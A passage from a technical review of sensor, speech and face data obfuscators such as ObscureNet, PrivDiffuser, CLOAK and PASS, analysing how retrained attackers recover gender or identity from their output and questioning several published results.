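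ObscureNet therefore adds a discriminator, a network that tries to predict the private attribute from the code. The encoder trains to make it fail. For a private attribute y, the encoder and decoder together reduce

reconstruction error + β · KL + α · log P(y | z)

where P(y | z) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true value. The last term is the one from the 2020 method with its sign reversed. Latent shifting separates the codes by gender so that the obfuscator can move them, while ObscureNet tries to make the codes of men and women indistinguishable so that the decoder has to rely on the gender it receives. With the discriminator, the fixed attacker's accuracy on MotionSense fell from 61.60% to 17.06%. The gains on MobiAct were smaller, from 22.31% to 14.39% for gender and from 24.69% to 11.54% for weight group.

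The discriminator, a single four-layer network, has the same weakness as the training opponents in other adversarial obfuscators.

Hajihassnai and colleagues describe three ways of setting the attribute that the decoder receives.

- Deterministic modification infers the private attribute from the window and always replaces it with the same other value.
- Probabilistic modification picks one of the possible values at random for each window, which may turn out to be the true one.
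- The randomised approach gives the decoder a list of random non-negative numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.7 for "man" and 0.3 for "woman". It does not need to infer the private attribute at all, so the device can run one classifier fewer.

The researchers chose α and β to bring the fixed attacker's accuracy under the deterministic rule as close to zero as possible, without considering re-identification. This is a reasonable way to test whether the decoder follows its input. However, random modification protects people from an attacker with labelled examples only if the code itself contains no evidence of the private attribute, and the values that do best on the decoder test may not do best against re-identification.

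### Retrained attackers against ObscureNet

For the labelled attack, Hajihassnai and colleagues trained a model on a random 20% of the obfuscated windows, with their true private labels, and used it to attack the remaining 80%. The table compares this attack's average accuracy over 20 runs with the fixed attacker's accuracy on the same kind of output.

| Private attribute | Modification | Fixed attacker | Labelled attacker | Chance level |
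|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, MotionSense | Deterministic | 16.95% | 94.54% | 50% |
| Gender, MotionSense | Probabilistic | 54.32% | 78.2% | 50% |
| Gender, MotionSense | Randomised | 58.49% | 78.85% | 50% |
| Gender, MobiAct | Deterministic | 14.43% | 92.24% | 50% |
| Gender, MobiAct | Probabilistic | 52.70% | 68.02% | 50% |
| Gender, MobiAct | Randomised | 54.20% | 68.91% | 50% |
| Weight group, MobiAct | Deterministic | 11.47% | 84.79% | 33.3% |
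| Weight group, MobiAct | Probabilistic | 49.78% | 60.39% | 33.3% |
| Weight group, MobiAct | Randomised | 43.02% | 46.87% | 33.3% |

Deterministic modification provided little protection. On MotionSense, the labelled attacker was slightly more accurate than a classifier on unaltered data, and in the other two tasks it was five to seven points less accurate. Most of this accuracy is possible without retraining, since swapping the fixed attacker's answers would give about 83% for gender on MotionSense and 86% on MobiAct.

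Random modification reduced the labelled attacker's accuracy in every task. For gender, the fixed attacker's results would suggest a privacy loss of 3 to 8 points, but the labelled attacker's results show a loss of 18 to 29. Sending the decoder a random list instead of a random gender made almost no difference.

The results for weight group are harder to interpret. Hajihassnai and colleagues say that both kinds of random modification reduce the fixed attacker to random guessing, but 49.78% is 16 points above chance for three groups. It is also higher than their description implies. If the obfuscator picks each group with equal probability, it keeps the true group a third of the time. With accuracies of about 92% for unchanged groups and 11% for changed ones, the average should be around 38%. When Yang and Ardakanian tested a version of ObscureNet with random changes as a baseline for Blinder,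 their fixed attacker did score 38.68%.

A figure near 50% is consistent with the obfuscator keeping the true group half the time. That would itself leak the private attribute, because an attacker who took the group in the output as the true one would be right for half the windows. This leak could explain some of the labelled attacker's 60.39% and some of the 13-point advantage of the randomised approach, which never uses the person's inferred group.

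The labels for the two gender tasks may also be swapped in the ObscureNet paper's chart, which the table follows. Hajihassani reproduces this chart in the thesis, but the text there gives 94.54% and 78% as results for MobiAct. The chart also shows 93.72% for AAE on MobiAct, which matches the 93.7% that Hajihassani and colleagues had reported for AAE on MotionSense. If the labels are swapped, the apparent disagreement between the two papers about AAE on MotionSense disappears.

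Whether the labels were exchanged affects how much ObscureNet improves on latent shifting. If they are correct as printed, ObscureNet's 78.2% on MotionSense is no better than the 77.2% for latent shifting with a coin flip, so the discriminator gave no visible benefit against an attacker with labelled examples. If they were exchanged, ObscureNet's figure would be 68.02%, an improvement of about nine points. In both cases, deterministic modification fails and random modification leaves a substantial leak.

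A single ObscureNet model can hide gender and weight group together. With random modification, a fixed attacker recovered gender from this model's output with about 52% accuracy, but the paper reports no result for a labelled attacker. Yang and Ardakanian include the labelled attack in the threat model for Blinder, which also draws the private attribute at random, but their accuracy figures come from a classifier trained on unaltered data.

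### Why random changes leave evidence

Random modification would be perfect under one condition. The output x′ depends on the code and on the attribute that the decoder receives. If the obfuscator draws that attribute without regard to the person, and the code contains no evidence of the true attribute s, then x′ contains none either:

P(s | x′) = P(s)

If the code contained no evidence of the private attribute, seeing a window would not change the attacker's probabilities, and no attacker could do better than always guessing the most common value. Accuracy clearly above that level means the code still contains evidence. The choice of encoder and decoder could in principle also reveal something, because it depends on the inferred activity, but everyone in these datasets performed much the same activities.

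Latent shifting is almost certain to leave some evidence of the private attribute because it changes only the average of the codes. Suppose that each code is a single number. Women's codes are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and men's with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 3. After the coin flips, half of each gender's codes are near 0 and half are near 20, so knowing which average a code is near doesn't help an attacker. But women's codes are still grouped more tightly around both averages than men's. An attacker who answers "woman" whenever a code is within 1.57 of the nearer average, and "man" otherwise, will be right for 88% of women's windows and 60% of men's. With equal numbers of each, that is 74% overall, even though the coin flips were fair and unpredictable.

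Real codes have several numbers, and men's and women's codes may differ in many ways besides their spread. A fixed attacker need not learn these differences, because it trains on unaltered data, where the averages distinguish men from women much better. A labelled attacker trains on altered output, where the averages no longer help, so it learns to use whatever differences remain.

ObscureNet tries to remove all such differences, but only its discriminator checks whether they are gone. Even if some remain, random modification makes the attack harder, because the same leftover evidence may look different in a window decoded as a man's than in one decoded as a woman's, and the attacker has to recognise it in both.

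Yang and Ardakanian tested whether Blinder's output still contained evidence of gender without using a classifier. They reduced each window to its 25 most important components and estimated the mutual information between those components and gender, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Blinder lowered the mutual information by around 75% after the first round of training, and it then stayed low. Some dependence remained, however, and an attacker would also have the part of the window that the components leave out.

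### Overlapping windows and familiar people

Part of the labelled attacker's success may come from the 92% overlap between neighbouring windows. When a random 20% of windows are labelled, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten windows nearest to a target is labelled, and each of those ten shares at least 61% of its samples with the target. The attacker could therefore get many targets right by matching them with nearly identical labelled movements.

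Random modification makes this matching harder but does not prevent it. Each moment of movement appears in about 13 windows, and the obfuscator alters each window separately, with its own random draw. Some altered windows will resemble a man's version of the movement and some a woman's. If the code retains details of the step, such as its timing, the attacker can still recognise that two windows came from the same few seconds.

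Removing the overlap would not be enough, because the same people supplied both the labelled examples and the targets. A model could learn to recognise each of the 24 people in MotionSense and link each one to a gender. The attack in the 2020 paper may have avoided the overlap if its targets came from the test trials, but the same 24 people took part in all the trials.

The MobiAct test data may well include people from the training data, although Hajihassani and colleagues describe the split as "subject-based", which could mean that the two sets had no people in common. Their gender classifier was right for 95% of unaltered windows in which people were standing still, and it is hard to see how it could identify the gender of someone it had not been trained on so reliably without any movement. This does not affect the attack on ObscureNet, because the 20% of windows with labels were a random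 sample of the same data as the targets.

Two further experiments would show how much of the leak is about gender. The more direct one is to train the attacker on some people's obfuscated windows and test it only on other people's. The other is to give each person an arbitrary label unrelated to gender and rerun the attack. If the attacker recovered these labels with 78% accuracy, it would be recognising people. Neither paper reports either experiment. Yang and Ardakanian did test Blinder against a fixed attacker on people who had not contributed to Blinder's training, and gender recognition stayed close to 50%. This shows that the defence carries over to new people, but not whether the attack does.

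### Pooling one person's windows

All these accuracies are for single windows, but an attacker can take a majority vote over many windows from the same user. The labelled attacker's accuracy of 68% for gender on MobiAct would rise to about 97% over 25 windows if the errors were independent. Twenty-five non-overlapping windows cover 2 minutes and 40 seconds of movement.

The errors are only partly independent. The obfuscator makes a new random choice for every window, so errors caused by those choices tend to cancel out in a vote. Errors caused by a person's build or gait recur in every window, so they do not cancel out.

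How much pooling helps depends on how the errors are distributed among people. If the attacker is right for 68% of every person's windows, the vote can approach 97% accuracy. But the attacker could also average 68% by being right for 80% of windows from three quarters of the people and 32% of windows from the rest. Even with independent errors within each person's data, the vote would then be right for almost everyone in the larger group and wrong for almost everyone else, so overall accuracy would rise only to about 75%. If the attacker were always right about some people and always wrong about the others, pooling would bring no gain.

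Neither paper reports accuracy per person, so we cannot tell these cases apart from the published figures. Hajihassani leaves it to future work to test whether the results vary between participants. This should not be difficult, since Hajihassnai and colleagues have published their code and the file of MobiAct participants needed to reproduce the results.

Pooling can be powerful on unaltered data. With 60 minutes of wrist movement, Saleheen and colleagues matched people to their recordings 94% of the time, and wrongly reported a match for at most 1.75% of people who were not in the database. This result supports the general method but does not show how much an attacker would gain against ObscureNet.

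The leak in the ObscureNet experiments is also a poor setting for pooling. If 20% of all windows have labels, practically everyone has some labelled windows. An attacker who could group the windows by person could then read someone's gender from one of their labels, without a classifier. Pooling is useful against people for whom the attacker has no labels, and the 68% was not measured on such people.

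An obfuscator could limit the effect of pooling by making one random choice per person and keeping it. If a woman's data always resembled a man's, the attacker would have no new draws to average over. Her apparent gender would also stay the same, whereas changes every few seconds would be a sign that someone had altered the data. But a single leaked label for her would reveal the choice and expose all her other windows. Evidence left in the code would also remain a problem, because it would recur in every window however the obfuscator made its choice.

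## Diffusion models that regenerate the record: PrivDiffuser and CLOAK

A diffusion model can protect a recording by generating a new one from random noise, using the original only as a guide. Yang and Ardakanian have built two such obfuscators. PrivDiffuser, published in 2025, generates the motion signal directly, while CLOAK (December 2025) generates a compressed code and then expands it. Both bring a fixed attacker's accuracy very close to chance. For PrivDiffuser, that is the only evidence of resistance to a labelled attacker, and its developers' own estimates of the information left in the output are evidence against such resistance. The evidence for CLOAK is stronger because a direct attack did little better than chance, though it was tested on only one dataset.

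### Building a window from noise

Training starts with a recorded window, x₀, and mixes it with random noise, ε, in 1,000 small steps. After t steps the result is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. With the noise schedule that both methods use, only about 0.6% of the window's original amplitude is left at the end. A neural network receives the mixture and the step number, and learns to predict the noise.

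To generate a window, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network's prediction to remove some of the noise. Both methods do this in 50 larger steps instead of 1,000. Without guidance, the result would be plausible movement, but the activity would be random and the movement wouldn't correspond to any particular person.

The new window has to show the same activity as the original, so PrivDiffuser includes an activity classifier. At every step, the noise-predicting network receives the 60 numbers that the classifier computes just before its final answer. Yang and Ardakanian use these numbers instead of the activity's name because they hold more detail, which makes the new window more realistic. But the extra detail can also include evidence of gender. If the network received only the word "walking", windows generated for women and for men would come from the same distribution.

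Ideally, every attribute that the guide does not specify takes a random value in the new window. Yang and Ardakanian call this white-listing, and it worked only partly on MobiAct. A fixed attacker's accuracy fell from 97.53% to 67.26% for gender, and from 91.74% to 55.86% for the three weight groups, when the guide specified only the activity. On MotionSense, white-listing alone reduced gender recognition accuracy to 51.34%.

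Research on images shows that the guide can carry enough information to identify a person. In *On the Importance of Conditioning for Privacy-Preserving Data Augmentation*, Lorenz, Ludwig and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models that regenerate pictures of people from depth maps or outlines. The new pictures look very different to a human observer, but a model that Lorenz and colleagues trained to re-identify people picked the right person out of a pool of candidates more than 69% of the time. Starting from noise is therefore not enough to protect privacy. The 69% figure does not transfer to motion data, because depth maps and outlines presumably carry much more information about a person than the 60 numbers in PrivDiffuser do.

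### The guidance formula

At each step, PrivDiffuser replaces the network's ordinary noise prediction with

(1 + w₁) · ε(x_t, z) − w₁ · ε(x_t) + w₂ · √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(s | z, x̂₀)

Here z stands for the 60 activity numbers and s for the true value of the private attribute.

The first two terms preserve the activity. The network predicts the noise once with z and once without it, and the difference between the predictions shows what makes a window typical of that activity. At w₁ = 0 the formula uses only the prediction made with z. Larger values of w₁ amplify the difference, which makes the window more recognisable as walking or jogging.

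The last term hides the private attribute. A second classifier estimates the probability of the user's true gender, and the gradient ∇ gives the change to the window that would raise this probability fastest. Because the program subtracts the predicted noise from the window, adding the gradient to the prediction moves the window in the direction that lowers the probability, and the weight w₂ sets how far. The classifier takes as input x̂₀, an estimate of the finished window, because Yang and Ardakanian found that classifiers trained on noisy windows did not converge properly.

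Users can change both weights after training, which is the main practical advantage over an adversarially trained autoencoder. But the weights interfere with each other. In tests on MotionSense, raising w₁ up to about 5 improved activity recognition, while higher values added little and could make gender easier to recognise again.

The last term also requires the obfuscator to know, or infer, the user's gender. Gender has only two values here, so pushing the output away from "man" moves it towards "woman", and a strong push has much the same effect as ObscureNet's fixed swap. The push can even add evidence of gender that the activity numbers did not contain, because it moves men's and women's windows in opposite directions.

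### Separating the activity from the private attribute

Pushing a window away from the user's gender can spoil the activity if the two share features. PrivDiffuser deals with this by changing how the gender classifier learns. Its training loss is

classification error + w₃ · I(z_s; activity)

where z_s is the classifier's internal description of the window and I is an estimate of the mutual information between that description and the activity. The penalty encourages the classifier to recognise gender from features that reveal little about the activity, so that the push leaves the activity alone.

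The penalty protects utility, but it does not remove gender from the 60 numbers that guide the model towards the activity. Yang and Ardakanian say a large w₁ leaks because the two are not separated. When they hid weight group on MobiAct, the penalty raised activity recognition from 94.93% to 97.03%, but on MotionSense it made almost no difference.

CLOAK works on the guide itself. In place of the activity classifier, Yang and Ardakanian train a contrastive encoder, a network that learns by comparing windows. Each comparison involves one window with description z, a second window of the same activity (z⁺), and several windows of other activities (z⁻). Training reduces

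−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(z, z⁻)/τ) ) ]

where sim measures how closely two descriptions point in the same direction and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. The loss is small when windows of the same activity have similar descriptions and windows of different activities do not. Many same-activity pairs consist of one man and one woman, so the encoder has a reason to ignore whatever distinguishes them. It needs no gender labels to learn this, and the same reasoning applies to age, weight or anything else unrelated to the activity.

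The reasoning depends on varied training data and a weak link between the activity and the private attribute. Even when both conditions hold, the loss has no term that directly penalises evidence of gender. Once the encoder's descriptions of walking and jogging are far apart, a small remaining difference between men's and women's walking adds very little to the loss.

Yang and Ardakanian measured the effect on AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken digits from 60 people. The estimated mutual information between the encoder's descriptions and the speaker's gender rose during the first five rounds of training, then fell by 67%. For age, accent and identity, it fell by 57% to 62%. These are large reductions, but about a third or more of the peak mutual information remained for each attribute.

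The second change in CLOAK is meant to make it faster. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each window into 60 numbers. The diffusion model then generates 60 new numbers, which the decoder expands into a full window. On the same graphics card, CLOAK took 28.9 milliseconds per window and PrivDiffuser took 136.4. Even in batches of 128 windows, CLOAK took 203.5 milliseconds per window on a small Nvidia Jetson computer, just over the 200 milliseconds between successive windows at 50 samples a second.

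### Results against a fixed attacker

The table gives activity recognition first, then the privacy loss in percentage points. The ObscureNet results are for its randomised version. In the WiFi-HAR dataset, ten people move between a radio transmitter and its receivers. The private attribute is whether a person weighs less than 80 kg.

| Dataset and private attribute | Unaltered data | ObscureNet | PrivDiffuser | CLOAK |
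|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionSense, gender | 97.47% / 43.52 | 94.96% / 3.46 | 96.32% / 0.04 | 97.20% / 0.02 |
| MobiAct, gender | 98.87% / 47.51 | 97.18% / 2.18 | 97.40% / 1.43 | 98.24% / 0.06 |
| MobiAct, weight group | 98.87% / 58.41 | 96.97% / 4.72 | 97.03% / 2.45 | 98.24% / 0.14 |
| WiFi-HAR, weight group | 97.83% / 49.13 | 86.37% / 1.43 | 88.18% / 0.79 | 95.39% / 0.18 |

CLOAK had the highest utility in every row, by a large margin on WiFi-HAR. On AudioMNIST, where the record is a list of speech features, it kept digit recognition at 98.81% with a privacy loss of 0.34 points for gender.

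PrivDiffuser reduced recognition of going upstairs, a rare activity in MobiAct, from 95.14% to 90.80% when hiding gender and to 86.76% when hiding weight group. Overall accuracy does not show these losses. When CLOAK hid gender on MobiAct, the F1 score for activity recognition was 88.25%, compared with 92.04% for unaltered data.

The smallest privacy losses are less precise than they look. CLOAK's loss of 0.02 points on MotionSense is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.56. Absolute differences averaging 0.02 could not vary that much, so some runs must have come out above 50% and others below, cancelling out in the average. The gap between 0.02 and 0.04 therefore isn't meaningful, though this makes no practical difference to the comparison with ObscureNet.

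Privacy loss can also be large when the attacker has learned nothing. For accent on AudioMNIST, CLOAK's privacy loss was 47 points because the classifier predicted the most common accent for nearly every recording, and the classifier's F1 score was under 6%.

### Tuning the attacker's accuracy to chance

Yang and Ardakanian chose w₁ and w₂ for PrivDiffuser so that the fixed attacker would score near chance, and they conclude that this makes PrivDiffuser robust to re-identification attacks. They report no attack with labelled examples. Their published paper has a badge for reproduced results, but the badge can only cover the experiments in the paper.

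The conclusion is half right. Avoiding an accuracy far below chance is necessary but not enough, especially when the developers have tuned the accuracy themselves. On MobiAct, the fixed attacker identifies gender 67% of the time without the push away from the true value. A strong enough push would make most windows resemble the opposite gender and take the accuracy below 50%. The accuracy must therefore cross 50% at some strength in between, however much evidence of gender the output contains.

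Suppose the push reversed the apparent gender in every standing window and had no effect on walking windows. If the two activities were equally common, the old classifier would be right exactly half the time. An attacker with a few labelled examples from each activity could keep the classifier's answers for walking, reverse them for standing, and be right nearly always.

One of PrivDiffuser's tests suggests that its output can reveal gender even when a gender classifier fails. Yang and Ardakanian set it to hide gender, weight group and identity together on MobiAct. The fixed attacker's gender classifier scored 50.35%, but a separate classifier identified the right person in 15.62% of windows, more than five times the chance level for 36 people. An attacker with a list of the participants' genders could then guess the gender of the person identified. If the wrong identifications were random,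 this guess would be right about 57% of the time. The push probably makes wrong identifications of the opposite gender more common, which would lower that figure but also give a labelled attacker another pattern to learn.

### What the mutual-information estimates imply

Yang and Ardakanian also estimated how much PrivDiffuser's output reveals about gender on MobiAct without choosing a particular attacker. They used MINE, a neural network that estimates mutual information. For unaltered windows, the estimate was 0.683. With w₁ fixed at 5.8, it was 0.6428 without a push away from the true gender and 0.4512 at w₂ = 0.5, the lowest value they found. Stronger pushes raised it, to 0.6226 at w₂ = 2.5. They attribute this rise to overly strong pushes putting evidence of the opposite gender into the window, which is the same weakness as a fixed swap.

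The paper presents the fall to 0.4512 as confirmation that the method works. But the estimate can be converted into limits on the best possible attacker's accuracy, which are far above the 51.43% reported for the fixed attacker.

The calculation begins with the uncertainty about gender before anyone sees a window. For 20 men and 16 women who contribute equally, this entropy is 0.687 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Subtracting the mutual information leaves the uncertainty after seeing the altered window:

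H(s | x′) = 0.687 − 0.451 = 0.236 nats = 0.340 bits

Let e be the error rate of the best possible attacker. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that for a two-valued attribute

h(e) ≥ H(s | x′), where h(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

An attacker who is rarely wrong has little uncertainty left, so an attacker with 0.340 bits of uncertainty must make some errors. Solving h(e) = 0.340 gives a minimum error rate of e = 6.3%, so no attacker can be right more than about 94% of the time.

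The companion bound limits the error from the other side:

e ≤ ½ · H(s | x′) = 0.170

It holds because the best attacker's chance of being wrong about any single record is the smaller of the two probabilities, which is at most half the entropy in bits. The best attacker is therefore right at least 83% of the time.

If the results are taken at face value, an ideal attacker could reach 83% to 94% accuracy against PrivDiffuser's best setting in this test. Without the push, the range would be 97% to 99%.

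The paper does not give a unit, but nats fit the other results. A classifier that is right 97.53% of the time on unaltered windows implies at least 0.82 bits of mutual information, so 0.683 cannot be correct in bits. Even if the unit were bits, the limits for the altered windows would be 73% and 88%.

There are two reasons not to treat 83% as a measured attack result. The first is that the fixed attacker's 51.43% comes from output generated with w₁ = 2.5, while the mutual-information estimates come from output generated with w₁ = 5.8. A higher w₁ tends to let more evidence of gender through, so the output behind the 51.43% may contain less of it.

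The second reason is MINE itself. It trains a network to give high scores to real pairs of window and gender and low scores to shuffled pairs, and calculates the estimate from the gap:

average score of real pairs − log(average of exp(score) over shuffled pairs)

With unlimited data, the estimate can never exceed the true mutual information, and a poorly trained network will underestimate it. But when data is limited, the network can memorise individual windows and make the estimate too high. The risk is considerable here because the windows overlap and come from only 36 people, which gives the network many chances to recognise a person instead of a gender. The exponential also lets a few unusual pairs dominate the second average, which makes estimates unstable between runs. Yang and Ardakanian report one number per setting, with no spread, and don't say whether MINE had already trained on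 the windows used for the estimate.

The true figure could therefore be well below 0.4512, but it would have to be very far below to support the claim of robustness. Even if the estimate were twice the true value, the best attacker would still be right at least 67% of the time. An attack with labelled examples would be a much better test than either number.

### The labelled attack on CLOAK

Yang and Ardakanian ran such an attack on CLOAK, using MotionSense. They split the obfuscated windows nine to six, the same ratio as the trials in their other experiments, then trained a gender classifier on the larger part with the true labels and tested it on the rest. The attacker had labels for 60% of the data, three times the share in the attack on ObscureNet. If they also split the windows by trial, no test window overlapped with a training window. Possible overlap of this kind is one reason to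 doubt the ObscureNet results.

A convolutional network recovered gender with 54.00% accuracy, averaged over five runs, and a Transformer with nearly 2.8 times as many parameters reached 57.00%. Both networks score about 93% on unaltered data. An attacker with labelled examples had scored at least 68% against ObscureNet's random changes.

This is the best result so far in the experiments on motion data. The attack failed even though it used the kind of evidence that had worked against earlier methods, and even though the same people appeared in both parts of the data, which should have helped the attacker. How much this proves depends on why the attack failed.

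Yang and Ardakanian report that the convolutional network had trouble learning. Its accuracy was only 54.42% even on the windows it was trained on, and the training loss of both networks levelled off early. They take this as a sign that CLOAK had removed the evidence of gender.

Low training accuracy is weak support for that conclusion. With enough training, neural networks can often memorise labels unrelated to the data. A network with nothing useful to learn would then do well on the training windows and badly on the test windows. This network did badly on both, so training stopped or stalled before it had memorised much. It could have missed a faint pattern for the same reason.

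The proportions of men and women add to this doubt. Even on its training data, the convolutional network scored below the 58% it would have got by always answering "man", so it had not learned that simple rule. Its training settings came from the classifier for unaltered windows, and weaker evidence may need a different learning rate or longer training. Alternatively, the two classes may have been balanced before training, though the paper does not mention this. Chance would then be 50%, and the accuracies of 54% and 57% would indicate a small but real leak, which pooling over many windows could enlarge.

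The Transformer's result is also odd because its five runs varied so little, with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, compared with 1.26 for the convolutional network. Independent training runs rarely agree so closely unless each model gives the same answer to almost every input. A model that classified every window as a man's would have an accuracy equal to the proportion of men's windows in the test data, and 57% is a plausible value for that proportion. Alternatively, the 0.02 might be a fraction, meaning two percentage points. The paper doesn't report an F1 score or the number of "woman" predictions for this attack, either of which would settle the matter.

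A control experiment could show whether CLOAK's defence worked or the attacker was poorly trained. Yang and Ardakanian had working copies of ObscureNet and PrivDiffuser, which they used as baselines elsewhere in the paper. If the same training procedure had recovered gender from ObscureNet's output as accurately as in earlier work, its failure on CLOAK would be much stronger evidence that the defence works. Running the procedure on PrivDiffuser's output would also have provided the labelled attack that PrivDiffuser lacks. Testing other kinds of attacker would help too, since simple decision trees recovered much more private information from Olympus's output than neural networks did.

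MotionSense is also the easiest of the motion datasets for this purpose. The experiments reduce its recordings to two signals, the overall strength of acceleration and of rotation, but keep all six channels for MobiAct. PrivDiffuser's results also suggest that gender and activity are much less entangled in MotionSense. With guidance towards the activity alone, the fixed attacker scored 51.34% on MotionSense and 67.26% on MobiAct. CLOAK likewise needed only a very weak push away from the true gender on MotionSense, with a guidance weight of 0.008. It used a guidance weight of 0.05 to hide body-weight group on MobiAct, but no labelled attack has tested that setting.

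No independent group appears to have repeated the attack. Yang and Ardakanian have published CLOAK's code and the datasets are public, so other researchers could repeat the attack with a wider range of attackers. Because CLOAK starts from new noise every time, they could also generate many versions of each window and give the attacker far more training data than the original experiment did.

### Hiding gender while preserving identity

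An obfuscator cannot hide a private attribute that the public attribute reveals. This problem occurred in a milder form when Yang and Ardakanian configured CLOAK to preserve both activity and weight group on MobiAct. The fixed attacker's privacy loss for gender rose from 0.06 to 8.82 points, presumably because men and women differ in weight.

CLOAK's test on photographs is a much more extreme case, with the person's identity as the public attribute and gender as the private one. Yang and Ardakanian used 19,975 images of 33 people from Adience, a collection of faces. After obfuscation, a classifier trained on the original images recognised the person 96.61% of the time, down from 99.00%. Gender recognition fell from 99.86% to about 50%.

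If each identity belongs to one person, an attacker with a list of those people's genders can still recover gender. The attacker runs the identity classifier and looks up the gender of the predicted person, which is correct at least 96.61% of the time. Some wrong predictions will be people of the same gender, so the true figure would be around 98%. The attack needs only 33 gender labels and no training on obfuscated images. A better obfuscator could not prevent it without also making people harder to identify.

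However, the reported dependence between identity and gender does not fit this picture. Yang and Ardakanian estimated the mutual information between the two at 0.097, and between identity and age group at 0.872. They use the difference to explain why age was harder to hide. Hiding age reduced identity recognition to 84.22% and still left a privacy loss of 20.40 points. But if every identity had one gender, knowing the identity would remove all uncertainty about gender. With equal numbers of men's and women's images, the mutual information would then be 0.693 nats, about seven times the reported value.

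A value of 0.097 would be possible with one gender per identity if about 98% of the images showed the same gender. Alternatively, MINE may have produced a bad estimate, or the 33 "identities" may not be individual people.

The size of the dataset supports the third explanation. *Age and Gender Estimation of Unfiltered Faces* (Eidinger, Enbar and Hassner) describes Adience as 26,580 images of 2,284 people, or about 12 each. In the CLOAK experiment, each identity has about 605 images, and 33 people would have to account for three quarters of the collection. *MaSS* (2022), an earlier paper on a different obfuscator, counts 1,089 identity labels in a subset of only 5,340 images.

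The labels may instead refer to collections of photographs. Eidinger and colleagues took the images from albums that smartphones had automatically uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr, and Harvey and LaPlace (2021) traced them to 168 accounts. A person's phone usually contains pictures of relatives and friends of both genders. If the 33 labels are the largest accounts, or some similar grouping, identity would predict gender only weakly, as the estimate suggests. But the match is not exact, and the paper describes the labels as subjects and users.

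Even on this reading, some gender information remains. If men and women are equally common, a mutual information of 0.097 nats means that someone who knew each image's label, and which gender was more common under it, could guess gender correctly between 57% and 72% of the time. The fixed attacker's result of about 50% also doesn't reveal this leak. But we would then learn little from the experiment about hiding the gender of a recognisable person, because the public attribute would be the album a face came from. Anyone with the dataset could check this reading by counting how many of the 33 labels cover both men and women.

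## Replacing each record with another one: PASS

An obfuscator can also keep the user's record on the device and release someone else's instead. A phone might record a woman walking and send the app a stored recording of a man walking. PASS, short for Private Attributes protection with Stochastic data Substitution, works this way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *PASS* after showing that a newly trained attacker could recover gender and identity from the output of six earlier obfuscators. Against PASS, the same kind of attacker did no better than guessing on motion data. The speech scores imply that an attacker with several recordings of one speaker could still tell men from women, even though they look as good as the motion scores.

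### The probing attack

Chen and colleagues call their version of the labelled attack a probing attack. The attacker repeatedly runs labelled records through the deployed obfuscator and trains a new classifier on the output, without needing to know how the obfuscator works. On their conference poster, Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who takes the labelled records from a public dataset, but the attacker in their experiments has the obfuscator's own training data, which is a greater advantage.

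For MotionSense, the researchers used the usual split by trial, so the attacked windows did not overlap with the labelled ones, though both sets came from the same people.

They measure success with the normalised accuracy gain (NAG), which *MaSS* introduced:

NAG = max(0, (accuracy − guessing) / (accuracy on unaltered data − guessing))

"Guessing" means always giving the most common answer. In their MotionSense data, always answering "man" is right 57.0% of the time, and a classifier trained on unaltered windows is right 98.0% of the time. An attacker with 83.7% accuracy on obfuscated windows therefore has a NAG of (83.7 − 57.0) / (98.0 − 57.0), or 65%, which means the attacker keeps about two thirds of the advantage over guessing that unaltered data would give.

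The formula sets any result worse than guessing to zero. This matters little here, because an attacker trained on the obfuscated records would have learned to undo any simple reversal.

Uneven classes are a bigger problem. In AudioMNIST, 80% of the recordings are of men, so a classifier can beat guessing only if some released recordings are more likely to stand for a woman than a man. Suppose half of the released recordings stood only for men, and 40% of the other half stood for women. The best attacker would still always answer "man" and score a NAG of zero, although they could be certain of the speaker's gender for half the recordings.

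### Six obfuscators under attack

All six earlier methods use adversarial training. The table gives the NAG on MotionSense, first for the opponent trained with the obfuscator and then for the new attacker. The paper lists AAE as MSDA, and its tables apparently list ALR as ADV.

| Obfuscator | Gender, training opponent | Gender, new attacker | Identity, training opponent | Identity, new attacker |
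|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALR | 14.2% | 62.9% | 7.3% | 37.3% |
| GAP | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |
| AAE | 0.0% | 65.4% | 5.9% | 46.6% |
| BDQ | 18.2% | 56.0% | 5.8% | 30.8% |
| PPDAR | 0.2% | 65.7% | 0.9% | 49.8% |
| MaSS | 1.3% | 65.1% | 1.2% | 49.8% |

The new attacker identified gender with 79.9% to 83.9% accuracy. It also picked the right person out of 24 in 32% to 48% of windows, compared with 5.3% by guessing. The results for ALR and BDQ varied considerably over three runs, but their averages were far above those of the training opponents.

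Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, as were the two teams that had attacked AAE before. But they share no members with those teams, so their result is some independent confirmation that AAE leaks. All five members of Chen's team had also worked on MaSS, which did as badly as the others.

They compare the two kinds of attacker only on MotionSense. For speech and faces, they report results only for the new attacker. On AudioMNIST, five of the six methods left a NAG of 69% to 89% for gender. The exception, GAP, reduced it to 13% but made the spoken digits almost unrecognisable. On CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, the NAG for gender ranged from 83% to nearly 100%.

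A more powerful attacker does not always find much more. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) examines compressed codes for sending images. On CelebA, a larger classifier trained for ten times as long raised the measured leakage of an adversarially trained method only from 0.552 to 0.571. However, there was little to find, since even codes with no privacy defence scored just 0.564 with the original classifier. The larger classifier scored lower than the original in some tests, partly because it could overfit, so it is worth trying several attackers and reporting the best result.

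### Why MaSS looked safe

MaSS (Multi-attribute Selective Suppression) is a neural network that takes a record and random noise, and outputs an altered record in the same format. Its developers set an upper limit m on the mutual information between the output and each private attribute, and a lower limit for each useful attribute. A contrastive loss preserves other features that distinguish one record from another, even if nobody has labelled them.

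Like AAE, MaSS relies on an opponent's predictions in place of the true mutual information. The estimate is

estimated I(x′; s) = H(s) − average of [ −log(probability that the opponent gives to the true value) ]

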